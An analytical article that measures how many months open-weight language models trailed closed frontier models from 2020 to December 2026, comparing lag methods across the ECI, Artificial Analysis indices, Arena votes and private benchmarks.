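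If each open-weight model falls a tiny fraction of a point short, the average over levels barely changes, but the average over days rises from three weeks to six months. Under the strict rule, the April release is already three months behind on its first day, because closed models passed its level in January, and it is nine months behind by October.

Real releases are less regular than this, and allowing for near ties prevents the sudden jump. But a lag averaged over days gives more weight to open-weight records that stand for a long time, while a lag averaged over score levels gives more weight to new models that add many points.

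The average lag also depends on which groups of models are compared. On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The open-weight average is lower partly because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American model, was rated on par with the best closed model for a time in 2024.

### Converting points into months

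Dividing the score gap by the frontier's rate of progress provides a check on the lag. Epoch AI measured that rate at 14 ECI points a year, so the average gap of 8 points in early 2026 represents 8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months of progress. At 15 points a year, it would be 6.4 months.

That is well above four months and close to the six months that Epoch AI gets under the strict rule. The agreement makes sense because the score gap is also a simple difference between two scores, with no allowance for noise.

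For K2.6, the converted lag is within about 0.3 months of the strict look-back lag on both dates measured. On its release day, K2.6 was 6.1 points below the frontier, which converts to 5.3 months at 14 points a year, and the look-back lag was 5.0 months. On 28 May it was 7.8 points below, which converts to 6.6 months, and the look-back lag was 6.3 months. The conversion also avoids the problem of near misses. If K2.6 had scored a tenth of a point more or less, the converted lag would have changed by less than three days.

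Converting a score gap into a time lag requires the right rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that models that don't reason at length before answering improve by only 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would be 16 months. For a look-back lag, the right rate is that of the closed frontier over the months in question, because a long-run rate is misleading if the frontier has recently jumped or stalled.

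At 14 points a year, the score gap's interval of 7 to 11 points converts to a lag of 6.0 to 9.4 months. That whole range is above the four-month headline figure, so much of the difference between the two figures comes from the catch-up rule.

The October figures are less consistent. At 14 points a year, a gap of seven points converts to a lag of six months, compared with the October figure of 3.5 months. Progress was slower for much of that period, which makes the converted lag even longer. The allowance for noise explains part of the mismatch, as does comparing a lag averaged over levels with a score gap averaged over dates. The interval of 0 to 14 points also includes the 4 points that 3.5 months would represent.

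### Whether the lag grew from three months to four

When the May estimate came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as "widening slightly" since October, but the two published lags are weak evidence for that. The October figure was 3.5 months before rounding, so the increase may be as little as half a month. The new figure also lies well inside the October estimate's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Because one figure is an average over levels and the other an average over days, they could differ by this much even if the gap had not changed.

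The two figures also cover very different periods. The first spans almost three years, including the 14 months it took open models to match GPT-4 and the weeks in 2024 when Llama 3.1-405B had closed the gap, while the second spans five months. A real difference between them would show that the lag in early 2026 was longer than the average of the preceding years, but not that it had grown since October.

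The score gaps are easier to compare because Epoch AI averaged them over dates both times. The average gap rose from 7 points to 8, and the new interval of 7 to 11 lies inside the old one of 0 to 14.

However, the scores come from different editions of the index, and the October edition lacked scores for several recent open-weight models. Epoch AI warned at the time that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because the best open-weight model with a score was still the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. The later edition supports the warning, since Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released in July 2025, scores 3.6 points higher than that version of R1.

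A fairer test uses one edition and one method for both periods. These averages come from applying the same day-by-day calculation to the scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table:

| | January to October 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 5.0 points | 8.1 points |
| Average lag, strict rule | 4.4 months | 7.0 months |

On this evidence, the gap widened by more than the published figures indicate. The score gap is the more reliable of the two measures because it does not require a rule for when a model has caught up. But the starting point was unusually favourable to open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, only 34 days after o1, the first closed model to outscore it, and this short lag kept the 2025 average low. *How far behind are open models*, which uses individual benchmarks instead of the ECI, also finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release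 and has grown since. Open-weight models were probably further behind in early 2026 than during most of 2025, although the published change from three months to four does not establish this.

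## The lag from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, 2020 to 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on 28 May 2020 and offered it only through an API. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published the first open-weight models meant to replace it, but they were much smaller. GPT-J, released in 2021, had 6 billion weights, about as many as one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. GPT-NeoX, released in early 2022, had 20 billion.

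Meta was the first to publish weights for a model as large as GPT-3. It released OPT-175B on 2 May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The first downloadable model of this size that companies could build products on was BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face organised, released it on 6 July 2022, 25 months after GPT-3.

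These dates show when open-weight developers matched GPT-3's size, but it is much less certain whether they matched its capability. Epoch AI lists release dates for all five models but has no ECI score for any of them, so the index cannot show whether OPT-175B or BLOOM did as well as GPT-3 on tests.

A model's size is a poor substitute for its test results, as Epoch AI's scores show. MPT-30B, which the American company MosaicML released in June 2023, scored 99.7, while Meta's LLaMA-33B, about the same size and four months older, scored 108.7. Falcon-180B, slightly larger than GPT-3, came out in September 2023 and scored 113.6, almost three points less than Llama 2-70B, which had well under half as many weights. If OPT-175B and BLOOM both fell short of GPT-3, the first open-weight model to match it may have been LLaMA-65B in February 2023, which would make the lag 33 months.

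By May 2022, a model equal to GPT-3 would still have been behind the closed frontier, because OpenAI had released text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, in March. DeepMind and Google had built larger models, Gopher and PaLM, but had released neither. Unreleased models don't count towards the frontier, so the measured lag in these years understates how far ahead the leading laboratories were.

### Matching GPT-3.5

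Both groups have ECI scores from March 2023 onward. In the October 2025 edition of the index, GPT-4 scores 125.6, and LLaMA-65B, the best open-weight model on GPT-4's release day, scores 110.9. That gap of almost 15 points shrank to 9 when Meta released Llama 2-70B in July 2023 and was below 8 by the time Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December. The gap was 2.3 points on 7 May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 came out with a score of 125.3.

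Exactly when open-weight models passed GPT-3.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but the only version with a score, 119.6, came out a year later. Meta's Llama 3-70B, released on 18 April 2024, was the first open-weight model to beat that score, with 122.0. The first-match lag at that level is 17 months if the original GPT-3.5 was as good as the later version, and at least 13 months even if it wasn't, because GPT-4 had been above 119.6 since March 2023.

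Two models that nearly matched GPT-3.5 Turbo make the date even less certain. Mixtral scored 1.6 points below it, and Stable Beluga 2, which the British company Stability AI released in July 2023, scored 1.8 points below. If differences that small are noise, open-weight models caught up in four to eight months.

Cloutier and colleagues date the match later, to July 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B scored 86 on their composite for the early scaling era. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 75.7 on the same composite, and Llama 2-70B scores 39.9. July 2024 is 20 months after the launch of ChatGPT, but their claim that the lag halves with each era implies about 17 months for this one, so they probably count from early 2023. Llama 3.1-405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points, which suggests that it wasn't the first open-weight model to match it. Cloutier and colleagues picked one leading open-weight model at a time, so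 they could have missed another that passed 75.7 earlier.

The choice of closed model affects the measured lag just as much. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out that Llama 3-70B equalled or beat closed models only a few months older on several benchmarks. On the ECI, it also scored 1.8 points higher than Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, released six weeks earlier. But Claude 3 Sonnet was a mid-sized model, well below the closed frontier. GPT-4 had passed Llama 3-70B's score 13 months before Llama 3-70B was released, so the lag behind the best closed model was 13 months.

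### Matching GPT-4

The lag behind GPT-4 is usually given as 14 or 16 months, depending on whether a near tie counts as a match. Epoch AI's rule counts DeepSeek-V2's deficit of 0.3 points as a tie, which gives 14 months. Under the strict rule, DeepSeek-V2 fails, as does Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which missed by less than 0.2 points in June 2024. The first models to pass the strict rule were Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, by 0.1 points, and Llama 3.1-405B, by four points, both released on 23 July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4.

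The measured lag behind GPT-4 depends on which version of GPT-4 is used. OpenAI's June 2023 version scored 122.1 on the same index, 3.5 points below the March version, and Llama 3-70B came within 0.2 points of the June score in April 2024. On WeirdML, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* starts from the June version and still finds that more than a year passed before Llama 3.1-405B matched it.

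### Epoch AI's estimate of about one year

In November 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published a report on the gap between open and closed models. According to Time, they analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared the best open and closed ones on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also compared training compute, which had been a good guide to capability.

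Özcan and colleagues concluded that the best open model performed as well as closed models had about a year before. Their main example was Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The lag ranged from roughly 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark, with GPQA Diamond near the short end and MMLU near the long end. An estimate of about one year fairly summarizes the middle of this range, but it doesn't reliably indicate the lag in any one skill.

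Cottier and colleagues saw the lag as time for governments and laboratories to examine a new capability before open models had it. They expected the lag to shrink, and Time magazine named Meta's next model, Llama 4, as a likely cause if Meta released the weights. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues judged that the prediction had held for DeepSeek's models but that Llama 4 had disappointed.

### How Llama 3.1 was both late and level

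The 16-month lag for Llama 3.1-405B seems to contradict Epoch AI's later finding that the model was on par with the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The closed frontier had barely moved in between. GPT-4 scored 125.6 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June 2024, a rise of 4.4 points in 15 months. That is about 3.5 points a year, a quarter of the rate since September 2024. Llama 3.1-405B, with 129.7 points, covered nearly the whole rise in one release:

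| Closed record | ECI | Released | Months until Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.6 | 14 March 2023 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.8 | 4 March 2024 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | 127.7 | 9 April 2024 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 128.4 | 13 May 2024 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 20 June 2024 | 1.1 (0.3 points short) |

Both statements are therefore true. The first-match lag at GPT-4's level was 16 months under the strict rule, while the look-back lag on the day Meta released Llama 3.1-405B was one month, or zero if 0.3 points counts as a tie. At a score just one point above GPT-4's, the first-match lag was under five months, which helps explain how Epoch AI could report an average lag of 3.5 months over a period that included the 16-month wait to match GPT-4.

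The frontier may have been less flat than it appears from these scores. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, has no score in this edition. If it was already as good as the April 2024 version, closed models reached 127.7 five months earlier, and the lag at that level was 8.5 months instead of 3.4. Cloutier and colleagues agree that the frontier rose little beyond GPT-4 in this era. They attribute this to OpenAI designing GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Progress was more visible in difficult programming. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored significantly higher than GPT-4 on WeirdML.

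Calling Llama 3.1-405B "on par" is also generous. Its score of 129.7 is for the base model, before Meta trained it to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version, which most people would use, scored 128.1, slightly below GPT-4o. A later edition of the scores, on Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, gives the model 128 and ranks it third among the 67 models tracked at its release, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. By that ranking, it was a little over two months behind when it came out.

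The same page compares Llama 3.1-405B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on nine benchmarks, and Claude is ahead on eight. Its lead is small on most of them, including the exam-style tests MMLU (87% to 85%), GPQA Diamond (54% to 51%) and MATH Level 5 (52% to 50%). The lead is much larger on WeirdML, which tests unfamiliar programming tasks (31% to 21%), and on Cybench, which tests hacking skill (18% to 8%). Llama leads only on the OTIS Mock AIME, by 10% to 7%.

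Any lag measured in months is imprecise when the frontier is advancing slowly. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed developers took about three and a half months to gain one ECI point. At 14 points a year, a point takes less than a month. The two versions of Llama 3.1-405B differ by 1.7 points, which equals almost six months of progress at the average pace of 2023 and early 2024 but would matter little in 2026. Small differences between benchmarks could therefore produce large differences in the lag, which probably explains part of the range from 5 to 22 months.

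The ECI also gives a shorter lag than the "about one year" that Cottier and colleagues reported in early November 2024. At that time, the best open-weight models scored just under 130, a level that closed models had passed on 20 June, so the look-back lag was about four and a half months. The November report treated Llama 3.1-405B as equal to GPT-4, but it scores four points higher than GPT-4 on the later index.

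### The matches and their evidence

The table below lists the matches for this period, with two entries where the sources or rules disagree.

| Closed model | Released | First open-weight match | Released | Months | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | Size only, with dates from Epoch AI |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 13–17 | Higher score on the ECI (Epoch AI) |
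| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 17–20 | Composite of four tests (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 14 | Near tie on the ECI (Epoch AI) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 16 | November 2024 report (Time); higher score on the ECI |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 2 | Higher score on the ECI, base model only (Epoch AI) |
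| GPT-4o | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 7 | Near tie on the composite (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 1 | Near tie on the ECI (Epoch AI) |

The two entries for GPT-4o differ the most in proportion. Cloutier and colleagues give GPT-4o 95.5 points and Llama 3.1-405B 86, so in their view open-weight models didn't catch up until DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December. But in Epoch AI's results, Llama 3.1-405B did slightly better than GPT-4o on MMLU and GPQA Diamond and slightly worse on MATH Level 5.

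DeepSeek-V3's estimated lag depends heavily on the measure used. On the ECI, it was 3.4 months behind at release, because its score of 132.3 was below that of o1-preview, from September 2024, but above those of all earlier closed models. Cloutier and colleagues match it with GPT-4o, which puts it more than seven months behind. yaroslavvb, using the Artificial Analysis index, matches it with Claude 3 Opus and gets 9.8 months, the widest lag in that analysis. The ECI figure is the most trustworthy of the three for a model of this period, since the Artificial Analysis tests were too hard for most 2024 models and Cloutier and colleagues' composite uses only four benchmarks.

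Open-weight models also narrowed the gap in user votes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that the best closed model's lead on Chatbot Arena fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. Only the direction of that change is informative, because a percentage of an arena rating has no fixed meaning.

Llama 3.1-405B stayed close to the closed frontier for 51 days, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. At its high effort setting, o1-mini scored 136.8 on the ECI, which widened the score gap between open and closed models from 0.3 points to 7 in a day.

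## The lag from DeepSeek-R1 to late 2026

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its own reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview.

### What R1 matched

On the ECI, R1 scored higher than o1-preview, and the only closed model ahead of it was the full version of o1, released 34 days before R1. Raschka, using a different index, puts R1 130 days behind. OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini 130 days before R1, so at least one of them was already as good as R1 on that index.

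Cloutier and colleagues don't count R1 as a match for o1, because it scored 12.1 points lower on their tests. In their results, the first open-weight model to catch up was an updated R1, which DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025. That was 8.5 months after o1-preview and 5.3 months after the full o1, which came out in December 2024.

R1 stayed near the frontier only briefly. OpenAI's o3-mini came out eleven days later and scored 1.7 points higher on the ECI, in an edition that Epoch AI published with a comparison of China and the United States. By April 2025, o3 was 7.4 points ahead of R1.

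R1 had also caught up in only one kind of task. The reasoning-era tests consist of hard questions with short answers, and they don't show whether a model can work through a long job with software tools. Cloutier and colleagues make the sweeping claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they are right that later open-weight models can do much more of the coding that customers pay for.

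### Open-weight releases up to April 2026

The table uses the ECI edition that Epoch AI published in May 2026. It shows the strict look-back lag on the day of release, so near ties don't count as matches.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 2.1 |
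| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |

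Most of the increase happened in the second half of 2025. Between late July and the start of December, the open frontier rose by less than one point, while the closed frontier rose by six, from xAI's Grok 4 to Gemini 3 Pro. From December to 20 April, the two rose at a similar pace, with the open frontier gaining 5.1 points and the closed one 4.3.

All the models in the table set an open-weight record on the ECI except Kimi K2 Thinking, which fell just short of the Qwen model from July. Kimi K2 Thinking did much better on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where it scored 67 and trailed only the three-month-old GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). Its lag was therefore three months on that index and almost seven on the ECI.

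The two indices again ranked open-weight models differently in February 2026. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, Z.ai's GLM-5 took the open-weight lead on the Artificial Analysis index with 50 points. It scored 146.6 on the ECI, 1.6 points below Kimi K2.5, a model two weeks older.

### From Meta to Chinese developers

Every model in the table comes from a Chinese company, but in July 2024 the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek-V3 passed it in December 2024, and R1 extended DeepSeek's lead in January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues write that Meta's next attempt, Llama 4 Maverick, soon ended the momentum R1 had given open models.

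Meta then stopped publishing the weights of its best model. Muse Spark, released through an API on 8 April 2026, scored 155.1 on the ECI. Kimi K2.6, released twelve days later, scored 3.5 points lower. Closed models had first reached Muse Spark's level on 5 February, so if Meta had published the weights, the strict lag on 8 April would have been two months instead of eight. The lag therefore depends on whether companies choose to publish their models' weights, as well as on how capable those models are.

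OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b didn't restore the American lead either. It came out eleven days after Qwen3-235B Thinking and scored five points lower. Four Chinese companies set five records in nine months, so the best open-weight score kept rising even when one company's release fell short.

Developers' habits have also shifted, at least on some platforms. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), citing a CNBC report, covers usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In the latest week tracked as of 3 December, Chinese laboratories had 73% of the tokens and American laboratories had 19%. However, OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users, and the count does not separate open-weight models from closed ones. The same report cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which American models had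 81% of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026.

### The gap between China and the United States

Since 2023, all the models at the frontier of the ECI have been American. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months (range four to 14) compares Chinese models with American ones, so it does not measure the lag of open-weight models. The Chinese group includes closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is available only through an API and scores 145.3 in that edition, level with the company's open-weight Qwen3-235B Thinking. The American group includes open-weight models, so Llama 3.1-405B did not shorten China's lag in 2024, although it brought the open frontier almost level with the closed one. Mistral's models, which are French, are in neither group.

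The two measures have been closer since 2025 because the best Chinese model has usually been an open one. On 20 April 2026, for example, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba previewed its closed Qwen 3.6 Max, and Kimi scored 1.4 points higher. The measures could diverge again if Chinese companies keep more of their best models closed. In late November 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max ranked highest among Chinese models for web development on Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the site's rankings, put it ninth, with 1,752 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 17th, with 1,683.

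### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

yaroslavvb gives DeepSeek V4 Pro the smallest lag on record, 2.2 months. DeepSeek released the model in late April 2026, and on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index it matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out in February.

That record depends on the version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) used the earlier version 4.0 and gave V4 Pro 52, behind Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which both scored 54. Kimi K2.6 came out first, so on version 4.0 V4 Pro would not have set an open-weight record, and yaroslavvb's method would have excluded it. On version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave V4 Pro 44 and Kimi K2.6 43. Version 4.1 also doubled the gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, from 6 points to 12.

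The estimated lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 152.6 on the ECI, but Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025. An open-weight model as good as Sonnet 4.6 would therefore have been about five months behind on that index in late April 2026. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro is longer, at eight months.

GLM-5.2 was a larger step, raising the open-weight record on version 4.1 from 44 to 51 in mid-June and cutting the gap to Claude Fable 5 from 16 points to 9. Its lag was 3.4 months by yaroslavvb's calculation, but CAISI and Cloutier et al. both calculated about six months.

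### Releases from July to December 2026

Epoch AI's May table doesn't include models released after it. For the rest of the year, the best common scale is the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Raschka used. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the same family of methods as the ECI, so its scores remain comparable over time even when the firm changes its headline index.

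Raschka measures each lag from the day the open model's weights became public. For the two most recent models below, he names the closed model that each one matched. For the older ones, we inferred the closed model by counting back the number of days he gives.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
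| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview or o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

The date for Kimi K3 is Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights, but customers could already use the model through an API in mid-July. Moonshot also offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through an API in October, before publishing the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Until the weights are published, such a model is closed in practice. Analysts who use the API date will get a lag that is days or weeks shorter.

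Kimi K3 also shows how much a point or two can change the measured lag. On its headline index, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, which had scored 60 in June. That puts K3 at about 57, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. On these scores, Fable 5 would be the first closed model to have outscored K3, and the lag would be 48 days instead of 95.

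On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days and 31 points behind the closed frontier. Claude Fable 5 scored at least 323 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 368 in November, so the frontier rose by no more than 45 points in five months, or nine points a month. At that pace, the frontier takes at least 3.4 months to rise 31 points, which is roughly consistent with the 93-day lag.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was near the top only briefly. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models between 9 and 17 November, within two weeks of Moonshot publishing K3.1 Pro's weights. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points. That score isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 60 in June, because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests since then.

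Amazon (2026) compared several of the autumn's models when it introduced Ergo. The table gives results on DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, and on a private set of software tasks from Amazon's businesses.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Amazon Ergo | open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
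| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 69.2 | 55.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 60.1 | 40.8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open | 59.1 | 39.4 |

On DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model that Amazon tested, though Amazon did not test Fable 5.1 or 5.2. On the private tasks, it beats GPT-5.5, from April, but scores more than 20 points below the two closed models from September. Its lag on those tasks was therefore between 2 and 6.5 months when the weights came out.

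GLM-5.3 matches GPT-5.5 on the public test but scores 11 points lower on the private one. Mistral Large 4 trails GPT-5.5 on both, so it was more than six months behind when it was released in early November. It does beat GPT-5.5, though, by 57.8 to 47.3 on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automated office work.

Ergo's score warrants caution because Amazon had an obvious interest in the result, and a model it built for its own kind of work may well suit its own tasks. There is less reason to doubt the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed models on these grounds, since Amazon made none of them.

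User votes give the longest lag. ITHome reported that in the last week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's general ranking with 1,527 points, while Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model, was 22nd with 1,488. The difference is small in practice, because Gemini should win only about 56% of direct comparisons. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, still had 1,503 points, so by this measure Kimi K3 had yet to match a model almost ten months old. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored five points below K3, a difference within the margin of error, although it is clearly stronger on the Progress Index.

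### Whether the lag has been shrinking

The main evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where yaroslavvb's figures fall from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Cloutier and colleagues' claim that the catch-up time halves in each era also supports a shrinking lag.

On the ECI, by contrast, the lag grew after R1. The strict lag at release was about one month for R1 and about two for its May update, then between five and eight months for every open-weight record from December 2025 to April 2026. *How far behind are open models* also finds the smallest gap around R1.

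Much of this disagreement comes from the starting point. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 came out less than four weeks apart, but a trend that begins with V3 on the Artificial Analysis index starts at a lag of 9.8 months, while one that begins with R1 on the ECI starts at a lag of one month. The V3 figure is weak because the index's tests were too hard for most models of 2024. The R1 figure is also weak because it depends on R1 having beaten o1-preview, and the Progress Index doesn't show that it did.

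The mix of skills explains another part. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found the familiar decline in the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, then repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures from the same firm and averaged the lags for each month. The trend in that average is almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, but it grew moderately on most of the other measures.

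An index that gives coding a large weight will show open-weight models catching up, but a broader index may not. The autumn results are consistent with this. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on DeepSWE, but on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at the command line, it scores 35.7 against 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra.

Public benchmarks provide good evidence that open-weight models caught up in coding. The evidence does not establish that their lag in general capability has steadily shrunk. On the Progress Index, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it was only 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, so the lag in November 2026 was about as long as it had been more than two years earlier. On the ECI, the lag probably grew during 2025, and without scores for the later models, nobody can tell whether it has shrunk again since April 2026.

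### The prediction for 3 December 2026

The title of Dborin's post comes from a forecast he made in June. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and found that the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. He made the forecast half in jest, advising readers to cash in their pensions, and then used the flat average across 18 measures to explain why it might not come true.

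Dborin's forecast did not come true on the Progress Index. On the predicted date, the best open-weight model was three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the newest major release, had come out two days earlier and was almost six months behind. Dborin had extrapolated a different index, but a closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had taken the lead on that one too in November.

Someone who cared only about one coding test could judge open-weight models more favorably. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA is roughly what the downward trend in the coding lag implied, at least against the closed models that Amazon chose to test.

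The forecast was fragile even if the lag was really shrinking, because small changes in the data move the predicted date by months. A straight line from DeepSeek-V3's lag of 9.8 months to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 2.2 months reaches zero in mid-September 2026. If the line ends instead at GLM-5.2, which came less than two months after V4 Pro and lagged by 3.4 months, it reaches zero at the end of March 2027. Either line eventually falls below zero, which would mean that open-weight models were ahead of closed ones. Nothing in the record up to June 2026 showed that a developer able to take the lead would publish the weights, and Meta had just kept Muse Spark closed.

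## Errors that shrink or stretch the measured lag

When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it was three months behind the closed models on the Artificial Analysis index and almost seven on the ECI. On tasks set by METR, a non-profit that tests how much work AI models can do on their own, it was more than eight months behind. Real differences between skills cause some of this spread, and errors in the scores and dates cause the rest. Most of these errors bias the measured lag in a predictable direction, but few people have measured by how much.

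### Tuning to public tests

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without making the model much more capable. It can train the model on the published questions or close imitations of them, or keep adjusting the model until the score goes up, which researchers call hillclimbing. Published questions also get into training data by accident. If these effects raise the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones, the open-weight models reach each score too early and the lag looks too short.

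*How far behind are open models* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. It measures how long open-weight models took to reach a series of scores that closed models had already reached, counting each pair of models only once per benchmark. This left about 110 data points, which gave a lag of 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on the public ones.

The lag has grown since DeepSeek-R1 in both groups of benchmarks. The groups have no benchmarks in common, so a few unusual tests probably don't explain the trend. The result barely changes when the analysis includes only Chinese open-weight models, except before July 2024, when the Chinese models were further behind.

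Tuning may not account for all of the four-month difference between public and private tests, because the two groups also differ in who ran the tests. An audit in the same post found that a single evaluator had tested every model in the same way on only three of the nine public benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and the OTIS Mock AIME. About 70% of the GSM8K scores came from developers' own technical reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open-weight model that was the first to cross a threshold had a self-reported score. Developers tend to choose favourable settings when they test their own models, which would shorten the lag on public tests even if nobody had trained on the questions.

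Some of the private benchmarks could instead make the measured lag too long, because closed developers have had more chances to see the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC-AGI puzzles cannot be downloaded, but testers send them to closed models through the developers' own APIs, while open-weight models usually run on other companies' machines. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each supply two of the eight private benchmarks.

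A fairer comparison would set the three consistently run public benchmarks against the three private ones that a single evaluator ran in the same way: WeirdML, METR's tasks and SimpleBench (a set of everyday reasoning questions). That would remove most of the self-reported scores and leaks but leave few data points.

Readers of the post also objected that the private benchmarks lacked recent open-weight models. The newest open-weight result on ARC-AGI-2 was for Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, although CAISI had since measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46%. The post left out CAISI's result because CAISI's test conditions differ from those used for the other scores. For example, CAISI measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, but the model's official score was about 69%, so combining the two sources would have made V4 Pro look worse than it was.

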